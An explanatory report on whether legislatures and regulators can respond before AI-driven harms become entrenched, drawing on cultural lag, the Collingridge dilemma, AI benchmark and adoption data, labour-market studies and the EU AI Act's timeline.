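# Whether laws and institutions can respond in time to change driven by AI

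## The claim that AI outpaces institutional response

The best artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve significantly from one month to the next, while a major law usually takes years to write, negotiate and put into force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding assistants that can do many kinds of task. The worry is that harms from these systems will build up, and perhaps become permanent, before governments, regulators and courts respond effectively.

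Because of this mismatch, a rule can start to miss its target soon after lawmakers adopt it. Some governments use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to decide which developers must manage risks more strictly. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power while they work on an answer. A model can gain abilities this way without getting closer to the legal threshold, and Bengio and colleagues note that such thresholds may work less well as a result.

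Evidence about AI's risks also arrives slowly, so faster legislatures would not remove the difficulty. Officials who act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed to the risks in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

### Cultural lag, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The idea that institutions lag behind technology is much older than modern AI. The American sociologist William Ogburn called it cultural lag in his 1922 book *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*, which Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* identifies as his first systematic account of the subject. Ogburn separated material culture, such as tools and machines, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions that people fit to their material conditions. In his account, material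 culture changes first, and the two fit badly until adaptive culture adjusts. He attributed the delay to causes including vested interests, tradition, habit and social pressure, and he checked the hypothesis against the history of compensation for workplace accidents.

Floyd Allport's 1924 review of the book *Social Change* uses the family as an example. The move from farming to industry upset the family's economic and social organisation, and the resulting troubles lasted until compulsory public schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws dealt with them. In this account the institutions do catch up. Compulsory schooling worked for later children, but came too late for those who had already grown up without it.

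David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to expect that catching up might be harder than that. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, recounts his 1980 argument that society can control a technology fairly easily in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, and it implies that Ogburn's delay makes the remedy harder as well as later. Part of the difficulty is political. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and obstruct later attempts at control.

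Collingridge thought that late control could sometimes work, but that some technologies were much harder to correct than others, especially those with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He therefore recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on innovation policy cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his work.

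The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The name comes from a project at Arizona State University that led to a book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The book adds to the work of Ogburn and Collingridge by comparing how the speeds of technological and legal change have shifted. In his chapter, Marchant presents evidence that computing power and biological knowledge were growing exponentially. He also argues that legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts had become slower over the preceding decades, so that both trends were widening the gap.

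Some of what people blame on the speed of technology results from how laws are drafted, and legislatures could avoid it without working faster. Marchant's example of a law that aged badly is the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act, which placed heavier duties on states the further they were from meeting the existing ozone limit. The Act also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit regularly. When the agency changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense. Congress could have foreseen this from the review requirement.

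In the introduction to the same book, Andrew Askland gives two reasons against waiting to act until a technology is close to the market. Lawmakers who begin late have to learn a complicated subject in a hurry. The technology may also be "locked in" by then, meaning that other technical and economic systems depend on it and its design is difficult or impossible to change.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. It argues that slow legal institutions worsen the Collingridge dilemma, and that many risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) became apparent only after the systems were in wide use. Some critics fear haste more than delay, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents the objection that rushing to govern new technology may sacrifice the law's durability and generality.

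### Response time and its three delays

To say that an institution is too slow, one needs to know when its response time starts and ends. Response time runs from the first detectable sign of a harm until a public measure takes effect on it. It consists of the time it takes to notice the harm (recognition delay), choose a measure (decision delay), and put that measure into force (implementation delay).

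Suppose officials need four years to notice a harm, two years to agree on a law and two more to bring it into force. The response takes eight years, and the legislature's debate accounts for only a quarter of that. Halving the debate would save one year, while better statistics might save more by revealing the harm sooner. The decision can also take much less time if a regulator already has the powers it needs, because no new statute is required.

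*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay differently, into three lags. The paper covers embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world, and mainly its effects on work. Observational lag is the time until the spread of these machines, and their effects on people's tasks, become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response, such as a regulatory review or a retraining scheme. Distributive lag is the time between a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment and support reaching the affected workers and regions.

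Observational lag is close to recognition delay. Institutional lag mostly covers decision delay, but it includes some implementation delay where Liu requires money or help to have arrived. Distributive lag has no single counterpart because it covers both the decision and the implementation of one kind of remedy, support for people who have lost out. Liu's lags can overlap and do not always come in order, so they do not add up to a total as the three delays do. Liu points out that workers may wait a long time for support even when officials can clearly see where the robots are.

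The two schemes also use different end points. Liu's lag ends when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This sensibly excludes empty gestures, but a formal review can run for years before it changes anything for the people concerned. Response time ends only when the measure has an effect, so it will often be longer.

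Liu also warns against measuring response time alone. A government might respond promptly to every robot that companies report and still miss most of the problem if companies report only a small share of their robots or leave out what happens to workers' tasks.

### Slow-onset harm and entrenchment

Slow-onset harms are the hardest to recognize because they build up through many small changes over years, with no accident, mass layoff or scandal to draw attention. Liu describes a warehouse in which robots take over moving goods while the workers go on picking, packing and checking. Employment statistics show the same people in the same jobs and generally do not capture changes in their tasks, the pace of work or the hours spent on each activity.

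A hypothetical example shows how such a harm might become hard to reverse. In one country, accountants learn their trade by spending several years on routine checking under a senior colleague. AI systems become good at routine checking, and firms stop hiring juniors. No one loses a job, and the senior accountants get more done than before, so clients are content and profits rise. Each firm has made a reasonable decision, and no firm has a duty to look after the profession as a whole.

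Five years later, few accountants have five years' experience. This makes recruiting harder but hardly seems to call for government action. After fifteen years, many of the seniors have retired, and few people are left who can tell when an AI system has made a serious mistake in a difficult case. The government now offers to pay firms to train juniors. If it takes ten years to train a competent senior accountant, the offer cannot help much for a decade, and most of the people who could have taught the juniors have already gone.

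The first detectable sign in this scenario is a fall in junior hiring, which might appear in the first year. At that point it would look much like the effect of a weak economy, and people who are never hired are harder to track than people who are dismissed. Officials would need to see the fall persist through a recovery, or have data on what firms were using in place of juniors, before they could be confident about the cause.

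Entrenchment is the point after which a harm can no longer be undone at acceptable cost. The definition refers to cost because very few harms are strictly impossible to undo. The country could rebuild its accounting profession in a generation if it were willing to pay for foreign teachers and put up with bad audits in the meantime. Collingridge's related measure, "control cost", is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.

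Collingridge, however, wrote mostly about technologies becoming entrenched, and a harm can become entrenched even when the technology that caused it has not. The government in the story could ban AI from accounting in year fifteen and the software would be gone the next day, but there would still be a shortage of experienced accountants.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the worry about AI and slow institutions becomes an argument that one can take apart:

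1. Change driven by AI is fast, and it is getting faster where it matters for the harm in question.
2. Institutions need years to respond.
3. AI shortens the course of some harms by more than institutions can shorten their response.
4. Once a harm is entrenched, a response cannot restore what people have lost.

The conclusion is that some slow harms will outrun correction.

The pacing problem supplies little more than the first two premises, which are not enough. Law can trail technology for decades and still correct the problem eventually, as it did in Ogburn's account of the industrial family. A lag becomes a permanent loss when the law misses a deadline, after which the change is too entrenched to reverse. Liu similarly calls governance lag a "risk multiplier" because slow government determines whether anyone detects and reduces worker displacement before it becomes entrenched, though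 it does not itself displace workers.

The third premise depends on compression, the shortening of the time between a harm's first sign and its entrenchment. It rests in turn on asymmetric acceleration, a speeding-up of technology that human deliberation and institutional schedules do not share. Let *R* stand for response time and *E* for the time from first sign to entrenchment. A measure comes in time if *R* is less than *E*, where

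*R* = recognition delay + decision delay + implementation delay.

Compression makes *E* smaller, but whether an institution can still respond in time depends on how much time it had to spare. If a harm used to take thirty years to become entrenched and AI cuts this to fifteen, a government that takes eight years to respond still has seven years to spare. If AI cuts it to six, the same government is two years late. Showing that AI speeds up harms more than it speeds up institutions is therefore not quite enough for the argument. *E* must also fall below *R*, which depends on how fast the harm becomes and how slow the institution was to start with. A harm might also have been beyond correction before AI, in which case AI would not be the reason for the failure.

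Once a harm is entrenched, no response can restore what was lost. This premise is close to true by definition, given what entrenchment means. People disagree about which harms ever become entrenched, and how soon. A country that lost its experienced accountants, for example, might be able to recruit others from abroad, or AI systems might have become reliable enough that the loss mattered little.

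The conclusion covers only some slow harms, so a government that deals quickly with one AI problem does not refute it. Nor is one harm that institutions fail to address in time evidence that they are failing in general. For the junior accountants, the argument depends on how quickly firms adopt AI systems as well as on the systems improving every month. Firms have to buy the systems, trust them with the routine checking and reorganise the work around them before they stop hiring, and each step happens at its own pace.

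## How fast AI improves, spreads and changes the economy

The first premise, that change driven by AI is fast and getting faster, conflates three speeds. Capability is what the best systems can do, diffusion is how widely firms, households and public bodies use them, and economic effects are the resulting changes in output, pay and jobs. In 2026, capability is rising extremely quickly and diffusion fairly quickly, but most firms report no effect on how many people they employ.

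### Capability

Researchers measure capability mainly with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a player into small interactive environments without stating the rules or goal, so the player must work them out by exploring. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model had reached 62.7% by early September. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, though only with a special test setup.

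A model's score on the test depends heavily on its harness, the software that presents the task and manages what the model remembers between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the September model scored 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI, compared with 62.7% with the standard one. The November model scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The standard scores are the better guide to how much the models themselves improved, and they still rose from under 1% to about 70% in eight months.

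Scores have risen similarly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch revised the tier between the two scores, so the problems were not exactly the same, but the revision is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points.

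This progress surprised most people who made forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. According to Todd, the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath as a whole by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024 the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

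Forecasters made much smaller errors about the use of AI than about its abilities. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, so someone who ignored the benchmarks and predicted an ordinary labour market would have done well. The exercise is informal, because Todd chose which forecasts to include and some of them were Todd's own.

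Benchmarks also favour work whose answers are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on open-ended tasks. When frontier AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much office work is open-ended, which is one reason a firm may change little after a model gets a near-perfect score in mathematics.

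### How many people and firms use AI

The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, has tracked workers' use of generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Each round has about 5,000 respondents. They first read a short definition of generative AI that names products such as ChatGPT, and those with jobs are then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The economists who run the survey recruit respondents through a commercial panel, which is not a random sample of the population, and weight the answers to match official statistics. The survey's results for hours, earnings and industries are close to those of government surveys.

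The share answering yes slipped from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the fourth, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. It has since risen by between 1.7 and 3.4 percentage points every quarter, reaching 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. That growth is fast but fairly steady, without the sudden jumps of the benchmark scores. The true figure may be higher, because people do not always notice AI built into other software, such as the summaries above search results.

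The US Census Bureau surveys employers instead. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses in rotation, with about 200,000 surveyed every two weeks. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used AI only to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured share jumped to about 18%.

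The new wording of the survey question makes business use of AI appear to have grown faster than it did. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives the figures by size of business. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 12% reported using AI in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October 2026. The first increase combines real growth with the effect of the broader question. The second, about ten points in eight months, compares answers to the same question. Among businesses with fewer than 50 employees, only 21% to 24% report using AI. Later answers may not be comparable with these, because since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has followed an executive order and asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

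Other sources give very different totals. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of workers and firms in Europe and the United States. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of senior executives in four countries. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes an index that the financial company Ramp compiles from firms' spending.

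| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick and colleagues) | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI for the job | 45.2% of workers, second quarter of 2026 |
| Census business survey (Tabarrok) | US employers of all sizes | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | About 18% of firms, late 2025 |
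| EU firm survey (Bick and colleagues) | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Any of eight AI technologies on a list | 20% of firms, early 2025 |
| Executive survey (Yotzov and colleagues) | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Current use of AI technologies | 69% of firms, winter 2025–26 |
| Ramp AI Index (St. Louis Fed) | Corporate spending records | Payment for an AI product or service | More than half of firms, September 2026 |

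Much of the disagreement about AI adoption comes from counting different things, so estimates that differ can all be correct. A hypothetical town has ten firms of 200 people and ninety firms of five, and only the large firms use AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 82% of workers have an employer that does. If 40% of those workers use it themselves, 33% of all workers in the town use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found the same pattern in data from the end of 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI and 41% of workers used it, while 78% of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted it. Allen thinks that differences in samples and in the unit counted explain most of the variation between estimates.

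The wording of the question and the choice of respondent also affect the results. A list of eight technologies reminds people of uses they might not think of when asked a general question. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, but that can't fully explain why they report higher adoption. Bick and colleagues point out that in Germany the executive survey put adoption at 65% and the EU survey at 26%, even though the EU survey also goes to people who should know, such as heads of IT. They suspect that the executive survey includes too many large firms, and that asking executives about their own use of AI first makes them more likely to say their firm uses it.

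People who use AI at all may still use it very little. In late 2024, about three in ten American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only one in ten used it every workday, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate survey from early 2026, in which people were asked how many days they had used it in the past week and for roughly how long each day. 43% of American workers used it, but this use made up only 5.2% of all the hours that American workers worked. The paper calls this pattern "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five detailed occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six.

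The pace of AI adoption also varies by country. *Mind the Gap* reports that between mid-2025 and early 2026 the share of workers using generative AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France or Italy. German legislators therefore have somewhat more time than American ones to deal with harms that depend on workers using AI, though both face the same improvements in the models.

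AI has still spread quickly compared with earlier technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. On that measure, generative AI use at work has grown faster than personal computer (PC) use at work did, and overall use has outpaced both the PC and the internet by an even wider margin. About 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years, while the PC had reached 20% within three. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), object that this comparison ignores price and hours of use. A PC was expensive, so the people who bought one usually meant to use it, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free and forget about it. They think AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC if these differences are taken into account.

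Much longer delays are common when a technology requires people to reorganise their work. The economic historian Paul David described the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American factories got large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production around electric motors. The adoption figures for AI measure how many firms use it, and are a much weaker guide to how many have reorganised their work around it.

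### Effects on productivity and jobs

So far, few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks to get a high response rate. More than 90% reported no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. The executives who used AI did so for an average of an hour and a half a week.

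The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees who answered the same question expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Both are guesses, but even the executives' figure is small compared with normal labour market turnover over three years.

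Tabarrok compares two Census Bureau surveys that asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the last six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. AI use grew a great deal in between, so if AI were already cutting jobs on a large scale, more businesses would probably have reported a decrease.

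Some of the firms that use AI, however, have come to use it more extensively. Of the firms using AI in the later survey, 44% said it supported work that an employee already did and 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do. Within that 10%, the share saying AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. That 10% is only about 2% of all businesses, so the effect on the totals would be small even if these firms stopped hiring.

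The evidence of an effect on productivity is better. The American workers in *Mind the Gap* reported time savings equal to 2.3% of all working time, including that of people who do not use AI. Productivity has also grown faster in American industries that use more AI. An industry where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher had about 2.9 points of extra productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, compared with its earlier trend. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this, since growing industries may buy more new technology. They found no significant link in Europe for 2015 to 2019, which makes it less likely that the same industries had always been ahead. They found no clear link with employment in the United States or Europe.

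The employer surveys have two weaknesses as evidence about slow harms. They ended in January and February 2026, before most of that year's progress in AI capabilities. They also measured total employment, so a firm that replaces departing juniors with a few experienced people can truthfully report no change. Something close to this happens in the story of the accountants.

Payroll records, which include each worker's age and occupation, can reveal a change of this kind. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, first appeared in August 2025 and used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady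 or grew. If AI caused the difference, it was already reducing the number of people entering some careers while total employment looked healthy.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Economists also disagree about how to tell which jobs are exposed to AI. Payroll records do not show who uses AI, so researchers have to estimate each occupation's exposure. They may rate how much of the work AI could do, or sort chatbot conversations by task and match the tasks to occupations.

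Both methods are rough. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues compare them with what workers say they use AI for. Ratings of what AI could do explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the rating. Conversations are hard to match to occupations because the software that sorts them usually has no information about the user's job. It puts more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. For example, it files a lawyer's conversation about editing a contract under editing documents, even though the lawyer is drafting a legal document.

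Bick and colleagues conclude that exposure measures built from these conversations are probably inaccurate, and they list work by Brynjolfsson and co-authors among the studies that use them. Such errors could hide a real effect or produce a false one. For example, clerical workers use AI less than the measures predict. If employers cut young clerical staff because of older software or weak demand, a researcher relying on the measures would wrongly attribute the cuts to AI. The criticism also applies to more reassuring research. Bick and colleagues also list work by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, who reported in 2025 that they could find no discernible disruption of the labour market.

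The evidence on young workers is therefore suggestive but still unsettled, about four years after the decline began. This is an example of the recognition delay that officials face when deciding whether to act. Settling the question would require statistics that record both who uses AI and whom firms have stopped hiring, and few statistics cover both.

### The debate over "AI as normal technology"

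*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, makes the best-known case that AI will take decades to transform the economy. By "normal" they mean that people and organisations will adopt AI about as quickly as they adopted electricity and the internet. They count those as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

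They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, learn to use them well and change how they work. Some of these changes need many parties to agree. An accounting firm might buy an AI system in an afternoon but need a year to learn which of its mistakes to look for. The rules on who may sign an audit, and who pays if it is wrong, could take much longer to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their follow-up to the essay, uses air traffic control as a warning. Its systems still run on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

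On this account, better models do little to speed up the later stages, because the obstacles lie outside the models. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the follow-up that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that no new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this. The leaps of 2026 therefore do not refute their view, but for the same reason it is hard to test, and they acknowledge that many readers find its core almost tautological. Evidence can still contradict their predicted timescale of decades, which would be wrong if AI were doing a third of all office work by 2030.

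Current figures fit Kapoor and Narayanan's account well. Americans use AI for about a twentieth of their working hours, and nine in ten executives see no effect on jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) noted in their May newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the labour market. Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

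Critics reply that AI needs far less new infrastructure than electricity did. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, so a new model can reach them on the day of its release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which came into wide use within years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in their essay that people can have access to a tool for a long time before they change their habits to use it. Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey, 64% of firms using AI changed nothing about their business to do so, and 15% built new workflows. These firms found AI as easy to start using as the critics say, but most have yet to begin the reorganisation that took factories so long.

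AI agents might do part of that reorganisation themselves. The 2025 essay argued that people must build a great deal around a model, and gave the example of social media recommendation systems, where the ordinary code around the model can run to a million lines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that AI now writes much of this kind of code, and that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, wrote about 90% of its own. Kapoor and Narayanan have moved partway towards this view. In May 2026 they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents were working on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

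How much time agents save will depend on what is holding a firm back. An agent may be able to connect an AI model to an old database in a day, but it cannot grant itself a licence to practise medicine or decide who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Software companies will therefore probably change first, and hospitals much later. The Census answers are at least consistent with this: at least 92% of businesses reported no change in employment in every sector except information, which includes software.

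A slow start also does not guarantee slow change later. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still end in a break with the past. Suppose that checking a set of accounts takes ten steps, and AI becomes reliable at one more step every few months. After nine steps, the firm would still need a junior for the tenth, so it would keep the post. Once AI could do the last step, the firm could cut the post. Employment would then fall suddenly after two years of little change, although the technology had improved at the same rate throughout.

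The way people use AI shows signs of this kind of build-up. Bick and colleagues find that workers with more experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, which fits the idea that the main obstacle is learning to use it in the first place. If that is right, workers will use it for more tasks as they gain experience, even in occupations where few new people take it up. But the tenth step may be the hardest, or the law may reserve it for a human, and the job could then survive for a long time.

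The two sides disagree less about timing than their papers' titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong to doubt that the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It mainly disputes the idea that slow adoption makes AI an ordinary technology in the longer run. The period to 2035 matters more for the first premise. An eight-year response that began in 2026 would not take effect until 2034, so even gradual change over the next ten years could outpace it.

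Narayanan and Kapoor kept their central claim in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they reject the prediction of some AI executives that a century of progress will fit into a few years. But their tone has become more urgent. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, whereas measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda. They also say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", so they do not treat slow diffusion as a reason for governments to wait.

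Kapoor and Narayanan have also accepted that slow diffusion does not delay every harm. In May 2026 they wrote that an attacker can use AI to do damage without going through an organisation's slow adoption process. Someone can also become dependent on a chatbot at home without that process. Across the seven countries in *Mind the Gap*, 51% of workers used generative AI outside work and 34% used it for their jobs. Firms have to trust AI with the checking before they cut training posts for accountants, but harms from private use can follow soon after a new model's release.

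## How long legislatures take to pass AI laws

The second premise of the argument is that institutions need years to respond. Legislatures are the easiest institutions to check because they publish the date of almost every step. In the European Union (EU), laws that needed only one round of readings took an average of 17 months during the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, and those that needed a second took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). These figures cover only the decision delay, not the time taken to recognize a problem or implement the law.

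The 17-month average includes many easy cases. Of the 415 laws the Parliament completed in that term, 118 went through without a trilogue (a negotiation between the EU's three law-making institutions), up from 28 in the previous term. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) attributes the increase partly to urgent procedures and partly to codifications, which gather existing rules into one text. A disputed law on a new technology is likely to take longer than average.

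An average time would mean much less for the US Congress, because most bills never become law. Members introduced 16,601 bills and resolutions in the Congress of 2019–2021, and Congress enacted 2% of them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. That total includes some resolutions that were never meant to become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a bill's path as "rarely predictable".

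Official dates can also make Congress look faster than it is. Unfinished bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, so no successful bill can officially take more than two years to pass. Members began introducing bills against genetic discrimination in the mid-1990s. The bill that became law was introduced in January 2007, and the president signed it 16 months later, in May 2008. Counted from the first bills, the process took more than ten years.

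### Why statutes take so long

A legislature has limited time, and party leaders choose which bills get any of it. Congress now passes fewer laws than it used to, but much longer ones. In 1955–1956 it passed more than 1,000, averaging under two pages, according to the Pew Research Center. Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, counted 498 public laws averaging 14 pages in 2003–2004 and 362 averaging 24 pages in 2021–2022. A provision on AI may therefore have to be included in a large bill, where it can fail because of a dispute about something else.

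A bill in Congress can be stopped at any of several stages. It normally goes to a committee in each chamber, and most bills get no further. Both chambers then have to agree on identical wording. In the Senate, opponents can block all but the least controversial measures unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. Congress can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this is rare.

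Having to pass several stages can delay a bill for years, even if each stage is short. As a rough illustration, suppose a bill can be stopped at six points and has an 80% chance of getting past each one. If the chances are independent, it becomes law about 26% of the time. Sponsors who reintroduced it in every two-year Congress would need almost four attempts on average, or nearly eight years. In reality the chances are not independent, because a bill that party leaders want tends to do well at every stage, while one they dislike may never pass.

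The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, each amend the draft and then have to agree on one text. Negotiators from the three institutions held 973 meetings, called trilogues, to work out such agreements during the 2019–2024 term.

Companies and campaign groups lobby throughout this process on both sides of the Atlantic. In NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, an advocacy group, complains that Congress "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while states acted. It is hard to know how much of the delay lobbying explains. By September 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic supported independent watchdogs that could assess how companies develop AI, but Congress had not created any.

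Large regulatory laws usually allow some time between adoption and when the first duties apply, so that companies can set up tests and records and governments can appoint inspectors. This part of the delay is deliberate, and the legislature can lengthen it after the law has passed.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, shows how long the whole process can take. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

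Most of the dates below come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The third column shows the number of full months since the Commission's proposal.

| Date | Event | Months since proposal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 | Decision |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 | Decision |
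| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the text | 34 | Decision |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 | Decision ends, implementation begins |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 | Implementation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 | Implementation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply | 63 | Implementation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III uses | 79 | Implementation |
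| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to Annex I products | 87 | Implementation |

The EU's AI Act passed at first reading but took more than twice the average time for laws that do. It entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. The rules for high-risk uses will take even longer to implement, with 40 months from entry into force for Annex III and 48 for Annex I. The hypothetical government that took two years to agree on a law and two more to apply it was faster at both stages.

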